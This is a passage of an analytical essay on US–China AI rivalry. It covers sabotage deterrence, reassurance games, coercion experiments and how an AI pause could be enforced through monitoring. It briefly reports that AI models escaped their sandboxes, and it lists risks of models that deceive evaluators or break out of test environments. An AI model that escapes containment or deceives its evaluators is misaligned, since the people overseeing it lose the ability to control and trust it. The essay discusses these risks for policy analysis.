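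A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making trampling impossible. The leader could build AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or refuses to use them against other countries, or it could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. The follower would have to check that these limits work and that the leader has no secret systems without them. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Even a model that refused reliably could help invent something the military could use without it, or help build a successor without the same limits.

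The leader can more easily make a promise of restraint believable if the follower isn't sure that it faces a threat. Suppose the follower would act if it put the risk of being trampled by the United States at 20% or more. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States will get one first. If it is 90% sure that the United States would then trample it, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is enough for it to act. Measures that reduce the 90% to 70% bring the overall risk down to 17.5%, so even partial reassurance can be enough to keep it from acting.

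But the restraint Patell and Guest describe covers only threats to a country's survival. A leader could keep such a promise and still use its strength to dictate terms on trade, territory or AI, which is what the follower fears in Fearon's model. In the worked example, the follower needs to expect a later share of at least 0.32, and it may get much less if only its survival is guaranteed.

### The threat of sabotage

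The follower may also have some leverage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation. A rival could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. It would have reason to attack whether it feared that the leader would control its AI or lose control of it.

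Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position. There is some evidence that China could carry out such attacks. Patell and Guest cite a 2024 warning from American security agencies that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

In the base example, the no-deal payoffs are 40 for the leader and 20 for the follower. Suppose the threat of sabotage lowers the leader's no-deal payoff to 30. The leader's share of a deal then falls from 60 to 55, and the follower's rises from 40 to 45. Even if retaliation would lower the follower's no-deal payoff by 5 points, the follower would still get 42.5 from a deal.

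Sabotage can also make the leader's promises more believable, but only if the follower will still be able to disrupt the leader's AI in later years. In that case, the follower's prospects may never fall below the level at which a deal fails. If the leader's AI will soon be good enough to defend its own data centres, the follower has to use the threat early or lose it, and the leader's promises become hard to believe again.

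Deterrence also requires the follower to notice when the leader is bidding for dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function. Monitoring would therefore expose a state's military and economic secrets. A follower that lacks clear information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

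Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deal with this through espionage and more openness about data centres. But they list surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no purely technical solution and need constant adjustment.

Sabotage could also escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome. The threats alone might deter states from provocative projects, but states might also carry them out, even destroying data centres or chip supply chains. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller warns that covert attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish them.

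Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But making an attack less destructive may also make it more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might risk a limited strike with cyber or conventional weapons because it thinks it can contain the war.

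In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience, so that American AI development could survive an attack. In the worked example, if protection reduces what the follower can win by acting now from 0.4 to 0.3, acting is worth only 2, and a deal survives as long as *q* is at least 0.21. But protecting data centres also weakens the threat of sabotage, which gives the follower its leverage under MAIM. A leader that fully protects its AI therefore can't also rely on its own vulnerability to reassure its rival.

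### Whether the danger is overstated

The commitment problem is severe only if AI can make the leader much stronger, and Fearon himself doubts that it can do so against a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile, because the attacker could not test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even an attack with swarms of tiny AI-guided drones might leave dozens of warheads usable. In that case, China and Russia could still deter an invasion, however far behind they were in AI.

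Nuclear weapons also make it more dangerous for the follower to act. In the worked example, doubling the cost of fighting from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold for *q* only from 0.32 to 0.31, because the leader can also exploit the follower's greater fear of a later fight. But if the cost reaches 3, the follower never gains by acting, since it could get at least as much from the first period alone. A real chance of nuclear war would probably put the cost well above 3.

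The advantage may also be temporary. Suppose the leader concedes nothing while it is ahead, but the follower returns to its old position after two periods. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 3, or about 3.19, and the deal survives. If the follower takes three periods to recover, waiting is worth 2.97 and the deal narrowly fails. A follower that expects to catch up soon therefore has less reason to act, unless it thinks the leader will use the interval to make its advantage permanent.

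Governments may not believe that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Katzke and Futerman think a race risks war between great powers unless the leader's rivals don't know what is at stake, can't see the project, or believe they can win. They think a project of the necessary scale probably could not be kept secret. As governments learn more about AI, the main remaining protection against war would be a race close enough that rivals believe they can win, and a leader that pulls far ahead removes that protection.

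Estimates of the risk of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely, and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette, which wrote the 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, among those who consider it least likely. History offers some support for both views. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the normally pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, even though nuclear weapons were a far more certain threat than superintelligence is today.

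Mueller counters that a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack out of fear that it could. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable the rival's AI is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Powell's model suggests the opposite, because it assumes that both sides know everything and that the danger comes from how fast power shifts. Whether Kreps or Powell is the better guide depends on whether governments would be more alarmed by not knowing a rival's capabilities or by seeing the rival gain power quickly.

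So far, China has answered American pressure with export bans and diplomacy, and there is little public sign that it is considering an attack. But a follower can also reject a deal by continuing to race, which would harm it far less than a war. Even if preventive war is very unlikely, China has a reason not to sign if it expects the United States to rewrite any agreement once the American lead is large enough.

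## Does pressure make a rival more hostile, and can restraint reassure it?

A follower that worries about how the leader will use its strength has to guess what the leader wants from what the leader does. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of what happens next, which recommend opposite policies.

In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness. If a state makes a concession, the rival concludes that the state lacks the will to resist, so it demands more. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague within six months.

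In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. Pressure from another state confirms its fears, so it arms itself or retaliates. The state that applied the pressure knows it meant no harm, so it takes this reaction as proof of hostility and applies more pressure.

Spirals arise from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Chip controls fit this pattern. American officials want to keep a dangerous technology from a rival's military, while Chinese officials see an attempt to keep their country weak. China builds up its own chip industry and rents restricted chips abroad, which gives the United States reasons to tighten controls. But events would look much the same if China wanted to dominate other countries, so we can't tell from them which model is right.

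Suppose the leader can apply pressure or show restraint, and its payoff depends on what the rival wants.

| | Rival wants security | Rival wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Leader applies pressure | 30 | 40 |
| Leader shows restraint | 60 | 20 |

Restraint is the better policy if the rival is more than 40% likely to want security. If pressure on such a rival were worth 45 points instead of 30, because it did less damage, the threshold would rise to 57%. Jervis pointed out that Americans who argued about whether firmness works in general were often disagreeing about what the Soviet Union wanted. Much of the dispute over AI is likewise about what China wants.

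### How large a first concession has to be

States could escape the security dilemma if they could show each other what they want. Offensive realists, a school of political scientists, doubt that they can, arguing that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each must assume the worst. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that rational states can reassure each other with costly signals, as long as trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

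In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out Kydd's later version of the game with simple payoffs. Each state is either trustworthy or hostile and knows only its own type.

| What happens | A trustworthy state gets | A hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

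A hostile state always does better by defecting, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but a trustworthy state wants to cooperate if the other does, as in a stag hunt. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state is trustworthy. If the states play only once, a trustworthy state should cooperate only if its trust is at least 50%.

Suppose trust is 30%, too low for either state to cooperate. Kydd's solution is to add an opening round with stakes *s* times those of the main round. Each state sees what the other did in the opening round before it makes its main decision.

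A hostile state that defects in the opening round has a 30% chance of exploiting a trustworthy one, for an expected gain of 0.6*s*, but nobody trusts it afterwards. If it pretends to be trustworthy instead, it expects to lose 0.4*s* in the opening round and gain 0.6 in the main round by exploiting a state that believes it. Pretending stops being worthwhile once *s* reaches 0.6.

A trustworthy state that cooperates expects to lose 0.1*s* in the opening round and gain 0.6 in the main one. If it defects, it expects to gain 0.3*s* in the opening round and nothing in the main one. It is therefore willing to cooperate if *s* is at most 1.5. When *s* is between 0.6 and 1.5, only trustworthy states cooperate in the opening round, so each state learns whether the other is trustworthy. The same calculation for other levels of trust gives the following limits.

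| Trust at the start | Smallest opening stakes that expose a hostile state | Largest that a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

However low trust is, some opening stakes will work, but as trust falls, the stakes have to be smaller and the room for error shrinks. In the earlier example, an agreement on incident notice was a tenth the size of a full deal. At 10% trust, that is half the minimum, so a hostile state would sign too. The September agreement between the United States and China may therefore be useful without either side learning much about the other's intentions.

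In Kydd's game, both states move at the same time, but a leader that slows down first takes a risk before it knows whether the follower will do the same. The game also assumes that neither state changes its aims between rounds, whereas Patell and Guest warned that a leader that is trustworthy today may not stay that way.

### When restraint looks like weakness

Suppose a follower initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is trustworthy. If the leader makes a concession, the follower can update that estimate with Bayes' rule, dividing the probability that the leader is trustworthy and would make that concession by the overall probability of that concession.

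| Concession | Chance that a trustworthy leader makes it | Chance that a hostile leader makes it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Drastic | 10% | 1% | 81% |

The small concession risks too little to change the follower's mind. The drastic one is very convincing, but so risky that even a trustworthy leader would rarely make it. Only the moderate concession is both likely to be made and convincing enough to raise the follower's trust above the 50% needed for cooperation.

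Followers also notice the leader's other actions. Suppose a trustworthy leader is half as likely as a hostile one to keep tight export controls. If the leader makes the moderate concession but keeps the controls, trust rises only to 46%, and the follower still doesn't cooperate. Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping the chip controls has this problem. Each policy may be sensible on its own, but the controls make the slowdown less reassuring.

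The leader's reasons for slowing down matter too. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in 2026 after models escaped from their sandboxes. A developer might stop work on a model it can't contain, whatever its aims. If trustworthy and hostile leaders are equally likely to stop for this reason, the follower's trust stays at 30%.

A follower may also think that the leader has slowed down because it is in trouble, for example because it is short of money or has lost control of its models. Suppose the follower sees a 10% chance that the leader is trustworthy, a 50% chance that it is hostile and strong, and a 40% chance that it is hostile and in trouble. Suppose also that a trustworthy leader would slow down 80% of the time, a hostile and strong one 10% of the time, and a hostile one in trouble 90% of the time. When the leader slows down, the follower's trust rises only from 10% to 16%,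 while its belief that the leader is in trouble rises from 40% to 73%. A follower with aggressive aims would then push for more, as the deterrence model predicts, and even a defensive one might wait for better terms.

If the follower initially sees a 30% chance that the leader is trustworthy and only a 20% chance that the leader is in trouble, the same slowdown raises its trust to 51%. A leader is therefore more likely to reassure the follower if it slows down while it is visibly strong. This partly supports the case for building a lead before offering restraint. But if the leader builds that lead by pressuring the follower, it loses some of the trust that its restraint is meant to create.

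### Reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who together made 8,046 sets of decisions. In each game, the experimenters paired players at random and secretly made each one trustworthy or hostile. They told both players that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy. The opening stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the main stakes, and a player could earn up to a dollar in the main round.

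The players broadly behaved as Kydd predicted. When the opening stakes were lowest, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about who was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but fewer players risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the opening stakes were intermediate.

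However, players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Trustworthy pairs cooperated at best just over 40% of the time across all levels of trust, and 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, cooperation failed 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Players defected 43% of the time in opening rounds where a rational trustworthy player should have cooperated. Many of the defectors were too pessimistic about their partners. Defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

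So even a well-chosen concession between two well-meaning states could easily fail. Yoder and Haynes think experienced policymakers may behave more rationally than students. But policymakers also work in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. If governments behave the same way, early impressions could outweigh later signals, including costly ones.

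### Whether coercion hardens its target

In bargaining models, a threat discourages resistance by attaching a penalty to it. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether a threat can also make people more determined to resist. In February 2016 they asked 1,761 Americans to read about a tense dispute with China over access to the East China Sea. Some also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The table shows the share of each group willing to accept various losses to assert the American claim.

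| Willing to | No incident | Chinese attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

An attack could raise support for force simply by revealing that China is more aggressive than people thought. To test this, Dafoe and his co-authors wrote two more versions of the scenario, in which a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes. In one it narrowly missed the American plane, and in the other the planes collided and the American pilot died. Respondents judged China's intentions and capabilities about the same in both versions, but 58% supported force after the collision, compared with 46% after the near miss. In a final version the pilot died in a storm, and support for resisting China did not rise. Dafoe and his co-authors think the collision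 made people feel that their country's honour and reputation were at stake.

This experiment offers only limited evidence about export controls. The paper's review of history found that deaths are central to provocation, and refusing to sell chips doesn't kill anyone. The main sample was American, though the paper reports similar results from earlier pilot studies, including one in China. It does not claim that provocation usually outweighs the pressure to give in, and it leaves open when each effect is stronger.

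Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*. They found signs of the security dilemma in how both publics interpreted the other country's actions. Considering the other side's point of view did not reliably make people less suspicious. Its effect depended on what they already believed, and it could backfire. Abbe (2026), who reviewed research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns of the risks of relying on perspective taking.

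A powerful state may also struggle to meet Schelling's condition that the target must expect the pressure to end if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more believable but assurances less so. Its evidence is a nationally representative survey of Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. It concludes that powerful states need a reputation for restraint to coerce successfully. If so, a leader that wants something in return for lifting its controls should avoid a record of tightening them at every opportunity.

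### Do leaders react like survey respondents?

Leaders have more information than survey respondents and more to lose. They may use anger deliberately, or ignore an insult because a quarrel would harm their interests. Dafoe and colleagues cite President Kennedy, who held back when the Soviet Union shot down an American plane during the Cuban missile crisis. They also list incidents that states defused with an apology.

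Public anger can still limit what leaders are able to concede, even in China. Drawing on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. So when Chinese officials denounce American controls, they may make it harder for themselves to accept a deal later.

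Leaders can reduce the political damage of backing down by presenting it as a victory. In an experiment during a trade war between the United States and China, which the University of Hong Kong lists among its faculty's research, some ways of claiming victory made de-escalation less damaging for China's government. But the United States could undo that benefit by claiming victory in the same terms, even if it was the one backing down. An American president who announces that he has forced China to accept limits on AI could therefore make those limits harder for Xi to defend at home.

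None of these experiments measured what Xi or his advisers think. The experiments are better evidence that pressure causes domestic political damage than of how much it causes. Chinese leaders can suppress some public criticism and stir up or calm nationalist feeling, so they may have some control over the damage.

### Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay

Amodei's September essay called for both cooperation with China and tight controls on it, and Chinese officials and state media responded mostly to the controls. Two days after it was published, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Korea Times article *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

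Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was treating one executive's essay as government policy, though Trump had no intention of adopting it. In interviews with Global Times, technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

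The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to The Korea Times, he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. He also warned that tools like Anthropic's and OpenAI's could find software vulnerabilities in large numbers and threaten China's critical infrastructure. American officials say similar things about Chinese hackers. A frightened government in a security dilemma would be expected to publish such an article, but a government with hostile aims would also have good reason to publish it.

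Another irritant had come a few days earlier, when the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's commerce ministry had rejected the charge. So we can't tell how much of the anger was about Amodei.

Other Chinese voices were more open to cooperation. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, who told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need, for cooperation" on AI. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies. Kydd's argument suggests that this condition could be a useful test, because binding rules would burden American developers and China could see whether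 the government enforced them. The condition may also have been an excuse for delay.

The weekend after the foreign ministry's complaint, the two governments nevertheless agreed to open their dialogue on AI, and The Indian Express reported that Bessent called the talks "very successful". Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the newspaper that the ministry had objected to how Amodei framed his proposal and had taken no position on any particular way of slowing down. By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slowdown.

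Zhao's reading fits the evidence better. At home, China had also begun to take more seriously the risks that worry Amodei. The latest version of its AI safety framework identifies risks from models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is non-binding guidance and gives outside evaluators no right of access to training.

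The dialogue was not a response to the essay either. According to Associated Press, Chinese officials had said in May that the two countries had agreed to pursue talks on AI, though little had happened since. Angry words did not prevent a modest agreement that both governments already wanted, but they might still do harm in a negotiation over limits on training, where China would be giving up much more. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank, told reporters that the obvious question for China is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power.

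### Is hostility already counted in?

Supporters of pressure reply that China already believes the United States wants to hold it back, so it will learn nothing new from another round of controls. Bayes' rule partly supports them. Suppose a hostile leader would tighten controls 90% of the time and a trustworthy leader 45% of the time. New controls would then reduce the follower's trust from 50% to 33%, but if trust were already at 5%, it would fall only to about 2.6%.

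The same numbers also show why restraint could be worth trying. If the leader could have tightened controls and did not, the follower's trust would rise from 5% to 22%. If the leader passed up a second chance, and the follower treated this as independent evidence, trust would reach 61%, enough for cooperation in Kydd's game. A follower that expects the worst already expects pressure, so it learns little from pressure and much more from restraint.

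Low trust also leaves less room for error in later attempts at reassurance. At 5% trust, the opening stakes have to be between 10% and 11% of the main stakes. Two governments that can't measure trust or stakes precisely would be unlikely to hit such a narrow range. A small further loss of trust can therefore make later reassurance harder, even when it hardly changes how the follower behaves today.

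Provocation can also make people more hostile without changing their beliefs about a rival's intentions. In the collision experiment, respondents became more willing to use force even though they thought no worse of China's intentions. If chip controls have even a weak effect of this kind, each new measure could harden China's position, no matter how little China already expected from the United States.

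Provoking a rival may help a state show that it is resolved. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) models signals of resolve that also increase the target's resolve, and finds that this can make the signals more believable. A bluffing government has more to fear from an angrier opponent, so it is less likely to send such a signal. By this logic, China should take American controls more seriously because they risk a backlash. But to gain that credibility, the United States has to face an opponent that is less willing to concede.

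China's behaviour partly supports both sides. It retaliated against new American measures in 2024 and 2025, so its hostility could clearly still grow then, but it mostly held back after the chip rule of November 2026. It may have held back because it had come to expect such measures, or only because it had more to gain from the truce by then.

The United States has not yet tested whether restraint can reassure China. It has relaxed controls to sell chips, as with the H200, but it has not held back a new restriction and told China that the aim was to make an agreement possible. The example suggests that doing this once would leave trust well below the level needed for cooperation. The players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment cooperated less than the model predicts even when trust was high, so a real follower would probably need to see restraint several times before taking a risk of its own.

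## What keeps both sides to a pause once it is agreed?

Even when both sides want a pause, each has a reason to cheat. It could win the race through a breakout, which means secretly resuming development while the other side waits. No court can punish a great power for this, so a pause lasts only if each government expects to lose by breaking it.

Suppose a state gets *C* if both sides keep the pause, and *T* if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side does respond in time, both race and the cheating state gets *R*. With *p* as the probability that the other side finds the breakout and answers it in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

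*p* × (*C* − *R*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (*T* − *C*).

The left side is the expected loss from a failed breakout, and the right side is the expected gain from a successful one. The condition is the same as *p* ≥ (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *R*).

Governments that fear the race more can keep a pause with weaker verification. In the earlier race between two equal states, a joint pause was worth 60 points to each. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 90 and racing together 49.5, so the pause holds only if each side has at least a 74% chance of catching the other cheating in time. If the risk is 30%, those payoffs fall to 70 and 38.5, and a 32% chance is enough. If the risk is above 40%, neither state gains by racing alone.

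### Gan's agreement game

Gan turns this comparison into a game about a 36-month pause, with the same leader and follower as in his catch-up model. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances, the monitoring may expose it before the response window closes and its gain becomes decisive. The other side then decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

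Gan assigns survival a value of 1 and control of the technology a value of 4. Each country expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one of them breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

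| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The threat to restart deters a breakout only if the other side would carry it out. Under Gan's Proposition 3, that side would restart if the control it expects to recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a two-sided race. In the example, restarting recovers control worth 1.2 points and adds 0.8 in cost and danger, so the country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. If a two-sided race carried a risk above about 53%, waiting would be better and the threat would not be credible. Fear of a race therefore makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make a government unwilling to punish cheating.

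Proposition 4 adds the price of monitoring. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance of exposing a breakout within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. With the payoffs above, this chance has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, and it will pay no more than the 1.5 points it gains from a pause compared with a race. The pause can therefore hold only if

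ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)] ÷ *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ 27.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most that both countries will accept. With a window of 12 months, these are 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month. The pause can begin because the monitoring it needs is below the limit both countries will accept. It may still not happen, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will race.

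This margin is narrow. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives them only a 49% chance of exposing a breakout within 12 months. If the follower valued a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, deterring it from trying would require a 50% chance of exposure, and the pause would fail on the first day.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable but keep adding computing power. The later a secret programme starts, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. This leaves less time to detect the programme, so the pause requires more monitoring as it goes on.

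| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A country that refuses to join gets a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They reach that point at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If they instead kept monitoring at its initial level, the chance of catching a breakout in time would fall from 32% to 17% by month 24. Gan's Corollary 1 generalises this result to every such pause. If computing power keeps growing and nothing else changes, enforcement eventually requires more monitoring than both sides are willing to pay for.

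The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
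| A leader's breakout also becomes decisive sooner as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in an open race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

With monitoring at half the cost, the pause doesn't fail at month 31.8, because only about four months remain and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Matched safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. That raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to afford.

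The last two rows matter for the dispute over leverage. A follower with little computing power takes longer to catch up, which helps a pause last. But a follower that expects to do badly in an open race gains less from the pause, so it is more tempted to break out. So the follower's weak position, which lets the leader demand better terms, can also make the agreement end sooner.

Gan's most doubtful assumption is that a follower wins as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In his own simulation, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause still finishes first, so the dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that a country that breaks out can't stop and hide the evidence. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration.

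The risks in the game are also milder than those in the simulation, where a full race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If governments believed the simulated figures, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout. Its threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, but it still depends on computing power continuing to grow.

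### What inspectors learn

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the bigger problem is often what inspections reveal. To show that it is complying, a state has to let its rival see its weapons programmes, and the rival can use what it sees to plan an attack. Arms control is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without endangering the state that opens up, and often there is no such level.

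Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These three cases made up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq, the clearest example, had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the early 1990s, and full openness could have ended the sanctions against it. But the sites that inspectors wanted to see also housed the services that protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States wanted to overthrow him, so Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors.

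In Gan's example, if the secrets that inspectors learned were worth as much to a state as the inspections cost, the total burden of monitoring would double and the pause would never start.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who made a similar point about AI in the RAND collection, explained in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) which technologies have this problem. Limits are harder to check when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships at a distance, so states can check a limit on them without going aboard. Checking is also harder when a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, because a close inspection exposes much more than the banned activity. States can usually cope with one of these difficulties but rarely with both. AI has both, since the same chips can train a medical model or a weapons model, and one data centre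 may serve banks and the army.

Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by checking how much computing power a data centre uses for training, without reading what it computes. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring devices would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. But a state would still have to trust that its rival's devices and inspectors were not collecting other information.

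### Plan A

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published a detailed design for a pause in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* presents a scenario in which governments do what the group thinks they should. In this scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 without the deal.

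Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan rests on four principles:

- Governments buy time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving their successors.
- Developers publish everything about how they train their models.
- Other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly on powerful AI.
- Progress stays reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, both sides return to roughly where they started.

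Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The project expects the countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

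The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret programme would succeed below 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A low chance of success isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a programme can fail by being too slow without anyone noticing, which leaves the cheat little worse off. With Gan's payoffs, a successful breakout gains 0.7 and a discovered one loses 1.5, so cheating is deterred only if discovery is at least about half as likely as success. If the chance of success is 8%, the chance of discovery has to be at least about 4%. That is a low requirement, but the project's estimate doesn't show that inspectors would meet it.

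Publishing research partly solves Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors can't steal research that is already public. But it doesn't protect military secrets kept in the same buildings. It also brings the follower closer to the leader, as Plan A intends, and in Gan's model a smaller gap leaves less time to respond to a breakout.

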